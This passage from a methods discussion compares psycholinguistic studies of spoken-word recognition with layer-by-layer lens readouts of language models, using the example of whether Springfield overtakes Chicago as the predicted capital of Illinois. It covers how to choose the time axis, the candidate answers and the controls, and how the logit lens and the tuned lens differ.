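A link also needs evidence from outside the curves it is meant to explain. If a researcher tries several lenses and keeps the one that shows Springfield overtaking Chicago at a plausible layer, the plausible layer is no longer evidence for the lens. Eye-tracking researchers had the same problem with k, and later studies reduced it by keeping k at 7 for new data. Researchers studying language models can similarly choose the lens and its settings on one set of prompts and draw the curves for another. The simulations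 by McMurray and Magnuson suggest a second check, which is to start from known strengths and compare the readout with them. In a language model, a researcher can add a known amount of support for Chicago to the residual stream at one layer and see whether Chicago's curve rises there by a matching amount.

It also helps to redraw the curves with other settings, as Magnuson did with the waiting window. For a given lens and a single prompt, Springfield overtakes Chicago at the same layer at every temperature and for every set of candidates that includes both, because softmax preserves the order of the logits. The height of the curves, their steepness and the apparent size of Chicago's early lead all change with the temperature and the candidate set.

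## Choosing the time axis: input heard so far or layers passed

The curves for a listener and a language model can look alike, but their horizontal axes measure different things, and this difference weakens the analogy more than any other. A listener's axis is time since the start of the word, and the curve for "beetle" falls because the listener hears a "k" that doesn't fit it. The usual axis for a language model is layer number, and the prompt stays the same from the first layer to the last. If Springfield overtakes Chicago between layers 20 and 25, no new word has ruled Chicago out.

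Passing through layers is still partly like hearing more input, because information keeps arriving at the position where the model forms its answer. In "The capital of Illinois is", the vector at "is" starts with no information about Illinois. Attention blocks bring that information from the earlier position, perhaps over several layers. If Springfield's score begins to rise at layer 18, information about Illinois may have just reached the final position, which is a little like hearing the next sound. Or the information may have arrived in earlier layers, and a feed-forward block has only now used it.

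Patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run, can help separate these cases. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gave models short stories about family relations and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. It then restored the original internal state at a single position and layer. If restoring the state at the changed word brings back the original answer, later positions still depend on that word's state. If restoring it at the final position brings back the answer, the information has already arrived there. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly when the information moves to the final position. A candidate curve that moves during this transfer may be responding to incoming information, while one that moves afterwards reflects further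 computation on information already there.

### A grid of input by layer

The token axis matches a spoken word much more closely, because each added token narrows what can follow. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "Mississippi" into "Miss", "iss" and "ippi", and "Missouri" into "Miss" and "ouri". After the text "She grew up beside the", either river is possible. The table gives invented probabilities for the next token, read through a lens at three layers of a 30-layer model.

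| Layer | After "beside the" | After "Miss" | After "Mississ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (last) | "Miss" 9% | "iss" 58%, "ouri" 38% | "ippi" 97%, "ouri" 0% |
| 20 | "Miss" 4% | "iss" 30%, "ouri" 41% | "ippi" 60%, "ouri" 0% |
| 10 | "Miss" 0% | "iss" 1%, "ouri" 1% | "ippi" 2%, "ouri" 0% |

The top row corresponds to gating, because it shows the model's finished guess after each beginning. Multiplying along the row gives the probabilities of whole words. Before "Miss", Mississippi has a probability of 0.09 × 0.58 × 0.97, or 5%, and Missouri has 0.09 × 0.38, or 3%. After "Miss", these rise to 56% and 38%. Both rise by the same factor because "Miss" fits both words. After "iss", Mississippi has 97% and Missouri is ruled out.

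The middle column comes closest to processing time. Missouri leads at layer 20 and Mississippi at layer 30, although the input stays "She grew up beside the Miss". Most published curves for language models are columns like this, usually the one above the last token of the prompt.

A listener is still processing one sound when the next arrives, so input and processing advance together. A transformer separates them, because every token passes through all thirty layers and work on the next token starts again at layer 1 from that token's own vector. Attention at layer 10 can use what the model had computed at "Miss" by the end of layer 9, but nothing from higher layers. Missouri's 38% in the last layer after "Miss" therefore cannot suppress any candidate after "iss", since no later position uses it. In TRACE, a word's activation at one moment is the starting point for the next, and new sound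 arrives at the same time. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer at one token's position, while new evidence arrives from token to token.

Just above the input, the vector at "iss" contains little about the "Miss" before it, so a lens reading there may not reflect the whole word. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) identifies an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one. Before heads like this act, a candidate may be weak only because the model hasn't yet combined the word's tokens.

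Filling in the grid for an ordinary text model takes only one run over the complete sentence. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the internal states at "Miss" are the same whether or not the text continues. The columns cover unequal amounts of text, though, because a token may be a single letter or a long word. If a model stores "Chicago" as one token, a researcher can't present half of that token, and deleting letters from the end of a word may make the tokenizer split the remainder differently. Researchers can safely cut a word only at the boundaries between the tokens of its complete form.

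### Gating networks that learn from speech

Speech can be divided more finely. Havard and colleagues applied gating to a recurrent network, which took in sound one slice at a time, with slices 10 milliseconds apart. They had trained it to match photographs with captions spoken in a synthetic voice. Nothing in the training marked where words begin, but when they played it 80 object names one at a time, at least eight of the ten photographs it ranked closest showed the right object for half of the names.

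They then shortened the words from either end. The first two sounds of "giraffe" were enough for the network to find giraffes, but without the first consonant it found none. Across the 80 names, accuracy fell much faster when the beginning was cut than when the end was. People also rely on beginnings, but less heavily, since they can often work out a word whose first sound is missing. Havard and colleagues point out that their network's small vocabulary had few overlapping words, which helps explain why a short beginning could be enough.

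To look for competition, they chose 29 pairs of words that start alike and played increasingly long portions of the longer word in each pair. For each portion, they took the 50 closest photographs and counted how many had a caption containing each word. During "meter", the count for "meat" rose first. "Meter" appeared in the captions only when its final syllable arrived, and "meat" then disappeared. During "player", the count for "plate" rose first, began to fall when the last sound arrived, and remained high after the word ended. The two words did not rise together as equally strong hypotheses in either example, although the cohort model and TRACE would predict that they should.

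This is evidence about the order of events, but the count is a poor measure of activation. It includes only the top 50 photographs, so photographs of meters can displace photographs of meat even if the match between the sound and the meat hasn't changed. A word could also be moderately active for some time without any of its photographs reaching the top 50. And the count for "plate" may have stayed high because some photographs of baseball players have captions that mention home plate, so correct photographs were counted for the wrong word.

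Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, used real recordings and added one phoneme at each gate. They trained 20 copies of a similar network from different random starting points, and another 20 with an extra component, and tested them on 50 common nouns. At each gate they counted the cohort, meaning the words in the caption collection that began with the phonemes presented so far. As the cohort model predicts, the networks found the right photographs less often when the cohort was larger, even after the researchers controlled for the number of phonemes presented.

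The effect of the number of similar-sounding neighbours was less like the one seen in people. On average, the networks recognised nouns with many neighbours better, though the advantage shrank for words that were more frequent in training. Merkx and colleagues suggest that similar-sounding words help a learner with rare words but interfere with recognising common ones, and that their networks had not been trained enough for the second effect to dominate. The cohort result is firmer but, like the neighbourhood effect in people, it doesn't require inhibition.

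Merkx and colleagues' network processes sound both forwards and backwards, so its internal state at the first phoneme of a complete recording already reflects the last phoneme. To avoid this, they cut the recording at each gate and ran the network again on each shortened version. Anyone repeating the experiment can take the states at every gate from a single run only if the model can't use later input.

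### Speech models that have both axes

Some recent models process finely divided speech input through the many layers of a transformer. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied text models further trained on sentences that switch between written text and speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. A spoken word covers several speech tokens, so the researchers could plot results for every combination of layer and moment.

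The middle of the grid contains a good deal of text, even though nobody had trained these models to transcribe speech. In a model based on Llama 3.2, speech tokens dominate the lens readings in the first few layers, text tokens dominate from there until about layer 25, and speech tokens dominate again in the last three. Sternberg and colleagues checked whether the word being spoken appeared among the top ten candidates anywhere in its part of the grid. On short factual prompts, it did for 62% of words when they used the lens, 68% when they compared internal states with those that the same words produce in text, and 88% when they used classifiers trained for the purpose. Control words of similar frequency appeared much less often.

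Some of their examples, read along the rows, look very much like gating. The lens gives "why" early in "white", "king" early in "kingdom", and "pack" early in "Pakistan", and the full word appears as more of the sound comes in. Sternberg and colleagues call these exploratory observations and don't report how common they are, so the examples show that a cohort-like sequence can occur in such a model, but not that it usually does.

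The columns were less orderly. Sternberg and colleagues found both the current word and the predicted next word in the middle layers but no consistent order between them, although one might expect the model to identify the current word in lower layers and predict the next in higher ones. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar case in a model that can listen and speak at once. As a user said "pros and cons", the middle layers already gave "cons" at the word "and". A candidate in the grid may therefore be a word that has arrived or one that the model predicts, and a researcher has to decide which before calling it a competitor.

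The 62%, 68% and 88% figures don't measure timing, because a word counts as found if it appears at any layer and at any point during the word. This is a sensible way to test whether the information is present, but it merges the two axes, and a plot of the running total by layer can never fall.

Middle layers can also produce output that looks like a guess from partial input, even when the model has the complete input. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, in *Beyond Transcription*, showed this in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. They passed the state from a middle layer of the encoder straight to the decoder, skipping the layers above. In one recording the speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and continues for two more sentences. Given the state from layer 26 of 32, the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the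 bathroom." A person who had heard only the first three words might have guessed the same, but the encoder had the entire recording at every layer.

Glazer and colleagues also applied the lens to the decoder. On average, the probability of the token it eventually output stayed low until about layer 20 and then climbed steeply. Again, all the sound was available from the start, although on a graph the climb could be mistaken for a word becoming clear as someone speaks.

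### The case for treating layers as time

Even so, layers run in a fixed order, and some evidence suggests that this order resembles the order of events in a reader. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested 21 models against 15 sets of data from people reading. They used the lens to find each word's surprisal at every layer, which is

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

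An unexpected word has high surprisal and tends to take longer to read. For each layer, surprisal was tested by how much it improved a prediction of human responses that already accounted for word length and frequency.

The human measures range from fast to slow. First-pass gaze duration is the time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time, typically about 200 milliseconds. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence. Kuribayashi and colleagues concluded that early layers best fit gaze duration and self-paced reading, while later layers best fit the N400 and the Maze task. The table below shows some of their results, measured by how much layers from different fifths of the network improved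 the fit. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Texts and measure | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL sentences, first-pass gaze | 22.6 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |

The Natural Stories rows give the strongest evidence, because people read the same texts in both tasks and the pattern reverses completely. In the last row, the first fifth fits the N400 best, contrary to the general trend. But when the researchers used a lens with a trained correction for each layer, the last fifth fit better, at 37.1 against 11.3, so a layer's apparent timing can depend on the lens.

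It is also unclear whether speed explains the difference between the measures. In the Maze task, people judge which word fits the sentence so far, which is close to what a language model's last layer does. Deeper layers may fit the Maze data because both depend heavily on context, and slower responses may simply tend to depend more on context.

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, made a tighter comparison by taking two measures from the same eye movements. First-pass gaze leaves out later returns to a word and total gaze includes them. They summarised each model by its predictive depth, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer helps:

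predictive depth = sum of (k × gain at layer k) / (N × sum of the gains)

Here N is the number of layers. Total gaze had the greater predictive depth in all 12 models for readers of English as a second language with large vocabularies, and in 10 of the 12 for those with small vocabularies. This agrees with the idea that later behaviour matches deeper layers, but the average difference was only 0.05 for the large-vocabulary group, or two layers in a 40-layer model, and 0.03 for the small-vocabulary group. A model in which every layer helped equally would score just over 0.5. The actual scores ran from about 0.48 to 0.68, so no single layer corresponds to a first look or a second one.

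Hayakawa and Saggion also found that, in 10 of the 12 models, first-pass gaze matched slightly deeper layers for readers with small vocabularies. They connect this with the theory that people who recognise words less automatically rely more on context. If that explanation is right, layer depth tracks how much context a reader uses, which only sometimes corresponds to how much time has passed.

Brain recordings have much better timing. In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of nine patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. They trained a network to predict this activity from each layer of a small version of Whisper's encoder. Early layers matched best just before and around the start of a word, and middle layers matched best afterwards.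 One would expect this order if layers were like time, but the network could use sound from 0.2 seconds before the word's start to 2 seconds after it, even when predicting activity at the start itself. The early layers' advantage at word onset therefore doesn't show what anyone could have computed from the sound up to then. The researchers describe their layer comparisons as correlational.

Together, these studies suggest that lower layers often resemble faster or less context-dependent human responses, but they don't show how much time a layer represents. Allopenna and colleagues could convert TRACE's cycles into milliseconds because the model and the listeners processed the same speech, whereas layers have no comparable link to human timing.

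### Fixed depth and removable layers

People take longer to recognise harder words, such as rare ones. A transformer normally passes every token through all its layers, however obvious the next word is, so its answer comes after the same number of steps. The best available substitute for a response time is the layer at which the lens first gives the model's final answer. If layers are like time, that layer should be later for harder questions.

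In 2025, Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues each found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. Curth and colleagues tested this again with better control over difficulty. Each model had to combine a chain of two to ten family relations into a single word such as "daughter". In several of the larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer regardless of chain length.

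Patching showed that with longer chains, information about the relations tended to reach the final position earlier in the network, not later, but this did not hold when the researchers repeated the test on stories with more varied relations. A model might start sooner on a harder problem to leave more layers for the rest of the work, which a listener hearing a longer sentence cannot do.

When Curth and colleagues trained every part of the model further on the task, harder stories did need more layers before the answer appeared. But those models lost their general language ability and did badly on chains longer than the ones in training. Adjusting only the attention blocks preserved both abilities, and the layer at which the answer appeared then hardly varied with difficulty. The relation between depth and difficulty therefore depends on the model and its training, and a researcher who wants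 to treat the answer's layer as a response time has to establish the relation for that model.

Lad and colleagues tested the importance of layer order more directly. In eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards, they either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and swapping did less harm than deleting. The main exception was the first layer, where either change ruined the models' predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined the predictions of the Pythia models, but not the GPT-2 models.

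Order matters far more for neighbouring sounds in speech than for neighbouring layers. Swapping the last two sounds of "cats", for example, produces "cast". Layers could still resemble steps in a listener's processing, since the order of those steps may not matter either. TRACE applies the same rule at every cycle, so swapping two cycles while the input stays constant would change nothing. But the swapping results do undermine any precise reading of layer numbers. If layers 20 and 21 can be swapped with little effect on the answer, it hardly matters which of them comes just before Springfield becomes the leading candidate.

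### Which axis to use

The choice depends on what the researcher thinks changes from one point on the curve to the next. If the claim is that new evidence ruled a candidate in or out, the time axis should be the input heard so far. To measure this, the researcher presents longer and longer beginnings of the input and reads the last layer each time. This curve is the one to compare with human gating data or a prediction from the cohort model.

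Layers are the right axis for claims about how the model reaches an answer from a complete prompt, and the axis should be labeled "layer" or "fraction of depth" rather than "time". A crossing is best reported as a range of layers. Patching can show whether the relevant information was still reaching the final position in that range. Comparisons with eye-tracking curves need the whole grid of input positions and layers, because input and processing advance together in those curves.

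The Chicago and Springfield example so far is better tracked across layers, because "The capital of Illinois is" gives the model all its evidence at once. To get a curve more like the one for "beaker" and "beetle", a researcher could write a description that gives its clues one at a time, such as "a city in Illinois, with a large airport, where Abraham Lincoln practised law". The researcher could cut the description after each clue, add "The city is", and measure the model's support for both names at the last layer. Chicago should lead until the clue about Lincoln, then fall because of new input, as "beetle" does.

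## Choosing the candidate answers and the controls

A curve for Chicago is hard to interpret without curves for other words to compare it with. Allopenna and colleagues chose each of their four pictures for a different purpose, and a researcher can choose the words for a prompt in the same way.

### Four words for one prompt

In the prompt "The capital of Illinois is", Springfield is the target and corresponds to the beaker. Chicago corresponds to the beetle because it fits part of the prompt, being in Illinois. "Speaker" shares the end of "beaker" rather than the beginning, so its equivalent is a word that fits the other part of the prompt, such as Austin, which is a state capital but not in Illinois. The equivalent of the carriage is a city that fits neither part, such as Houston.

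Competitors can also be related to the target in meaning, closely or distantly. *An amodal shared resource model of language-mediated visual attention* reports a computer simulation of looking behaviour in which objects close in meaning to the spoken word received the most looks, distantly related objects fewer, and unrelated objects the fewest. People show the same ordering. A researcher should state how each competitor is related to the target, because "related" alone could cover very different amounts of support.

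The other curves are hard to interpret without the unrelated word. Suppose Chicago's logit rises from 1 to 5 between layers 10 and 20. The rise may be specific to Chicago, or it may only reflect that the model's internal state represents the answer as an American city. If Houston also rises from 1 to 5, none of Chicago's rise is specific to Chicago. If Houston rises only from 1 to 2, three of Chicago's four points are. This comparison requires the unrelated word to be a possible answer. The experimenter could have asked for the carriage, so the carriage's equivalent here is another city, not a word like "Thursday".

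The unrelated word also helps show whether a weakened competitor is still competing. In an eye-tracking study in German, Weber (2012) found that people looked less at common competitors when the sentence made them unlikely, but still looked at them more than at unrelated pictures. Without the unrelated pictures, the drop might have suggested that context had eliminated the competitors.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, built 62 questions about the capitals of 40 states and 22 countries. In 42 questions, the wrong answer is the most populous city, such as Chicago for Illinois. In the other 20, it is a city they did not expect to compete with the capital, such as Marseilles for France. They compared the right and wrong answers at each layer but did not include an unrelated word as a control.

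The 20 easier questions are a useful control, but the two groups also differ in how common the right and wrong answers are. Chicago is probably a more common word than Springfield, whereas Paris is more common than Marseilles. A general preference for common words would favour the wrong answer to the harder question and the right answer to the easier one, just as competition would. Testing unrelated words of matched frequency would help to separate the two explanations.

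### Rivals outside the set

Four curves show only how those four words compare with each other. The beaker experiment therefore left open whether listeners' looks reflected competition among all the words they knew or only among the names of the pictures. Magnuson, Tanenhaus and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Spoken Word Recognition in the Visual World Paradigm* by teaching seven students a language of 16 invented words.

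Each word, such as "pibo", named a geometric shape and had an onset competitor ("pibu") and a rhyme ("dibo"). Over two days of training, the students heard common words seven times per block, medium-frequency words three times and rare words once. In the important trials, they saw the shape for a common word beside three unrelated shapes with medium-frequency names. The word's competitors were not on the screen, but looks to the target still rose more slowly when those competitors were common than when they were rare. The curves separated at about 333 milliseconds and differed by an average of about 10 percentage points from then until 1,500 milliseconds.

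The result is suggestive, but the comparison involved only four words with common competitors and two with rare ones, and the difference in average looks was significant only in a one-tailed test. Tanenhaus and colleagues describe supporting evidence from English. Listeners heard "net" in recordings whose vowel came from either "neck" or the non-word "nep", so the vowel carried cues to the wrong final consonant. They were slower to look at the net when the vowel came from "neck" than when it came from "nep", although they had not heard the word "neck" or seen a picture of one during the experiment.

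These experiments count against the idea that listeners consider only the pictures. But the pictures may still influence listeners, and options listed in a prompt may influence a model. One version of the capitals task tells the model that the capital is either Springfield or Chicago, and Hu and colleagues average the results over both orders of the two names. If a researcher adds an unrelated word to such a task, such as "Houston", the prompt should list it too. Otherwise "Chicago" may score higher than "Houston" only because the model has just read it.

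Finding absent competitors is much easier in a language model, because a lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Two numbers are worth reporting at each layer:

share of the set = sum of P(word) over the chosen words
closed-set probability = P(word) / share of the set

The closed-set probability shows which candidate is ahead, but that lead matters little if the candidates together hold only a small share of the probability across the whole vocabulary. Curth and colleagues tracked this share in their study of family relations, using 14 possible answers such as "daughter" and "uncle". The share became very high about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model, then dipped near the end in almost all of them. They also scored each answer twice, once against the whole vocabulary and once against the other family words.

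The results for Phi-4-Reasoning, one of their models, show why this is necessary. At intermediate layers, its top token was the right answer for up to half of the hardest stories. By the last layer this had fallen to 10%, often because the model now ranked a fill-in-the-blank line, "\_\_\_", first. A plot of only "daughter" and "uncle" would not have shown that the blank had risen above both.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, asked Llama3-8B whether short texts were positive or negative. In the middle layers, one of the two top tokens was "neutral", a competitor that was not among the options. This affected their estimate of when the model had narrowed its choice to the permitted answers, which they defined as the first layer where the options filled the top places. In three other models, this estimate agreed well with a patching experiment that did not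 use a lens, but in Llama3-8B the estimated layer was too late.

A researcher can guard against this by listing the top ten tokens at each layer for some trial prompts before finalizing the candidate set. The share can also be low without a rival answer. Gupta and colleagues note that a model may continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world". If "the" gets most of the probability, ending the prompt with "is the city of" may shift it back to the city names.

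### Why common words lead early

Word frequency matters when choosing controls because people favor common words from the start. In the experiment with "bench", "bed" and "bell", people looked more at the bed before the sound had distinguished the words. They looked equally often at the bench and the bell, whose names are similarly rare, until 467 milliseconds. Dahan et al. (2001), in *Time course of frequency effects in spoken-word recognition*, considered whether common words start with higher activation, have stronger connections to their sounds, or benefit from a bias that affects only the final decision. The timing of the looks led them to reject the decision bias.

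*The temporal dynamics of ambiguity resolution* reports that people who heard short, ambiguous fragments tended to choose the more common word, and that word frequency still affected where people looked well after the sound had identified the word.

Gupta and colleagues report a similar early preference for common tokens in language models. They gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia, compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of the early choices from this group had changed by the last layer. The researchers attribute the preference to the early layers having too little context, which makes a common token the best guess. A listener in Shortlist B would behave the same way, because the probabilities stay close to the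 word frequencies when there is little evidence.

The early layers' preference for common tokens may reflect a principle that people and models share, but it may also come from the readout. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction at each layer before converting the internal state into scores. With the logit lens, which has no such correction, the early layers mostly favoured tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The tuned lens's correction is trained to make each layer's predictions match the model's final output. If the state at layer 1 contained nothing useful, the best correction would give every token its average probability and so rank common tokens highest, in which case the frequency information could come entirely from the lens.

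Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways whether the tuned lens exaggerates common tokens. On average, the lens gave tokens about the same probability in early layers as the model gave them in its final output, so it did not exaggerate common ones. But a lens applied to an empty state would pass this check too. They also retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

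The retraining is better evidence, but the lens could have learned from other common words to raise "the". *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that word frequency corresponds to a particular direction in the output vectors of BERT and GPT-2. If Pythia has such a direction, a lens that learns to push along it for "of" and "and" will raise "the" as well. The paper also reports that a bias in the last step of BERT and GPT-2 makes common words more probable and rare words less probable, which resembles the decision bias that Dahan et al. rejected for people.

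To decide whether the early lead of common words comes from the model or the lens, a researcher would change the model and measure its actual output. They would find the direction in the early internal state that the lens reads as frequency, remove it, and let the remaining layers run. If the model uses this information, its output should shift towards rarer words, and by more than it does after removing a random direction of the same size. If the output barely changes, the early lead comes mainly from the lens.

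Until someone has run that test on the model in question, an early lead for Chicago over Springfield could be a frequency effect. The unrelated word should be about as common as the competitor, counted with the model's own tokenizer, and should stay the same across conditions. In an earlier version of the "pibo" experiment, the unrelated shapes had common names when the target's absent competitors were common and rare names when those competitors were rare. Magnuson and colleagues could not tell which of the two had affected where participants looked, so they added words of medium frequency.

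### When a token is not an answer

Psychologists choose whole words, but a language model scores tokens, which aren't always whole words. If the tokenizer splits "New York" and "New Orleans" after "New", both answers have the same first token, so their curves are identical until the model has produced that token. Hu and colleagues score each answer by its first token. Under that rule, "Santa" would stand for Santa Fe, although Santa Barbara and Santa Claus also start with it.

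Answers of several tokens also appear at different layers from one-token answers. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that correct one-token answers appeared at around layer 15 on average, but the first token of a longer answer appeared at around layer 25. For three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12. A one-token competitor might therefore be more probable than a three-token target in the middle layers only because its name is shorter. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole name at the last layer, but it doesn't give a single curve across layers, because each token comes from a separate pass through the network. It is safest to use only one-token answers, as Curth and colleagues did when they left out the in-laws.

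The same word can also occupy several tokens in the vocabulary. "Chicago" with a space before it, "Chicago" without one and "chicago" may all have separate scores. In an example from Llama3-8B, Gupta and colleagues show several layers where the top two tokens are both "positive", one with a leading space and one without. Synonyms such as "Bombay" and "Mumbai" divide an answer's probability too. If three forms of one answer have 12%, 10% and 8%, a rival with a single form at 20% looks stronger than any of them, though the answer's total is 30%. The remedy is to add the probabilities of all forms, or to combine their logits z as

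combined logit = log(sum of eᶻ over the forms)

The researcher should include the same kinds of variant for every word in the set, since each extra form raises the total.

### A complete set for two capitals

Few city names are as common as Chicago, so an exact frequency match may be impossible. Using the same four words with two prompts largely avoids the problem, because each word has a different role in "The capital of Illinois is" than in "The capital of Texas is". The logits below are invented values for one middle layer.

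| Word | Role for Illinois | Role for Texas | Logit, Illinois | Logit, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springfield | target | capital elsewhere | 3 | 1 |
| Chicago | competitor in the state | unrelated | 6 | 4.5 |
| Austin | capital elsewhere | target | 2 | 4 |
| Houston | unrelated | competitor in the state | 4 | 5.5 |

Chicago's logit is 2 higher than Houston's after "Illinois" and 1 lower after "Texas". Half the difference between 2 and −1 is 1.5, the average amount by which naming a state favours its own largest city over the other one. The remaining 0.5 of Chicago's lead after "Illinois" is a preference for Chicago that appears with both prompts, whether it comes from frequency, tokenisation or the lens. The same calculation for Springfield and Austin gives 2. Chicago's logit is still twice Springfield's after "Illinois", but naming the state has already helped the capitals more than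 the large cities.

The uncorrected scores still matter, because they determine which answer is ahead. Psychologists likewise treat the early lead of "bed" as part of how people recognise words. The corrected scores measure only how much the prompt itself has contributed.

Illinois and Texas are suitable because neither capital is the state's largest city, and neither state's name appears in any of the four answers. Oklahoma City is unsuitable because a model could favour it by copying the state's name from the prompt. The four names start with different letters, and the researcher should confirm that each is a single token when preceded by a space. The prompts should end at "is" without a trailing space, because the space is part of the answer's token. Austin and Houston are also people's names, which inflates their frequency counts, but here the researcher compares each word with itself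 in another prompt.

Changing "capital" to "largest city" adds another control. Chicago then becomes the target and Springfield the competitor, so the researcher can separate the effect of the word "capital" from the effect of the state. The set also needs about twenty neutral tokens that are not cities, such as "Thursday", to test for suppression. Houston alone isn't enough, because a component that lowers every city outside Illinois would lower Houston too, and Chicago would seem to rise by comparison.

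Results from one pair of states could be peculiar to that pair, so the researcher should repeat the design with others, such as Michigan (Lansing and Detroit) and Oregon (Salem and Portland), dropping any pair whose names the tokenizer splits. For every prompt, the researcher should report the set's share of the probability and the top ten tokens alongside the four curves.

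## Reading each candidate's strength at each layer

Once the researcher has chosen the cities for a prompt, each city needs a score at every layer, but the model produces scores only after the last layer. A lens produces scores at earlier layers by applying the model's final steps, the rescaling and the unembedding, without running the remaining layers. The logit lens skips those layers entirely. The tuned lens replaces them with a correction trained to predict the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with the average effect they have on what the model writes. All three give the same scores at the last layer, where nothing remains to replace, but in the middle layers, whether Chicago ever scores above Springfield can depend on the lens.

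### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). If h is the internal state at some layer, norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the unembedding, then

logit lens scores = W norm(h)

The model's final state is h plus everything the later layers add, and the lens sets those additions to zero. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for the model's real output.

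The lens works only if a middle layer already stores "Chicago" along the direction that the unembedding uses for it. But nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation as GPT-2, and the lens would then return nonsense. This is less likely in transformers because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a direction stays the same unless some layer changes it. The usual training penalty on large weights also makes it less likely, because it favours many small changes over a few big ones.

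The lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but misses some of what the model has stored. When a text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, so a low curve in the middle layers doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

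The lens does much worse on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For the prompt "The capital of Illinois is", that token would be "is", and the researcher would be comparing cities that all rank below it.

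They also found that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the prompt. They averaged each token's probability over many positions in ordinary text, once through the lens and once at the final layer. With an unbiased lens, each token's two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits.

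A bias like this can look like competition. Suppose layers 21 to 30 of a model lower Chicago's logit by 2 on every prompt. The logit lens at layer 20 leaves this out, so it overstates Chicago's probability relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 7.4 (e²). Chicago's curve will fall between layers 20 and 30 even if the prompt is about cooking. On a graph for a prompt about Illinois, the same fall would look like a response to Springfield's rise.

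Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased curve can't represent a rational belief that changes with the evidence. In Shortlist B, for example, new sound can raise or lower a word's probability, but the average of the new probabilities, over all the speech a listener might hear, equals the current one. So if a token's curve falls on average across all prompts, it can't reflect Bayesian updating of this kind.

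### The tuned lens

To correct these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens scores = W norm(Ah + b)

The matrix A can undo a change of direction between layers, and the constant b can supply whatever the later layers add on every prompt. Training starts with no correction and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities on ordinary text. The tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens produced sensible predictions.

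The training target creates a different problem for measuring competition. Because the lens learns to predict the model's final output, it can show a winner before the model has computed one. Suppose that at layer 15 the hidden state contains "Illinois" and "capital", but the model has not yet computed the capital of Illinois. In the training text, hidden states containing "Illinois" often came before Springfield or Chicago, and those containing "capital" often came before the names of capitals. The lens can add these tendencies together, which puts Springfield ahead because it benefits from both.

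The lens could also understate the losing candidate's strength. If the state at layer 15 leans strongly towards Chicago, but later layers nearly always reverse this when "capital" is present, a lens that showed the full lean would make poor forecasts, so training would reduce the lean it shows. Both errors hide early competition. They may be small for any given prompt, because questions about state capitals make up a tiny part of ordinary text and the same A and b have to work for all of it.

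There is evidence that the tuned lens anticipates answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question with the answer "red" and the necessary intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers. It also showed "Mars" at some layers, but at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" at earlier layers and "red" at later ones.

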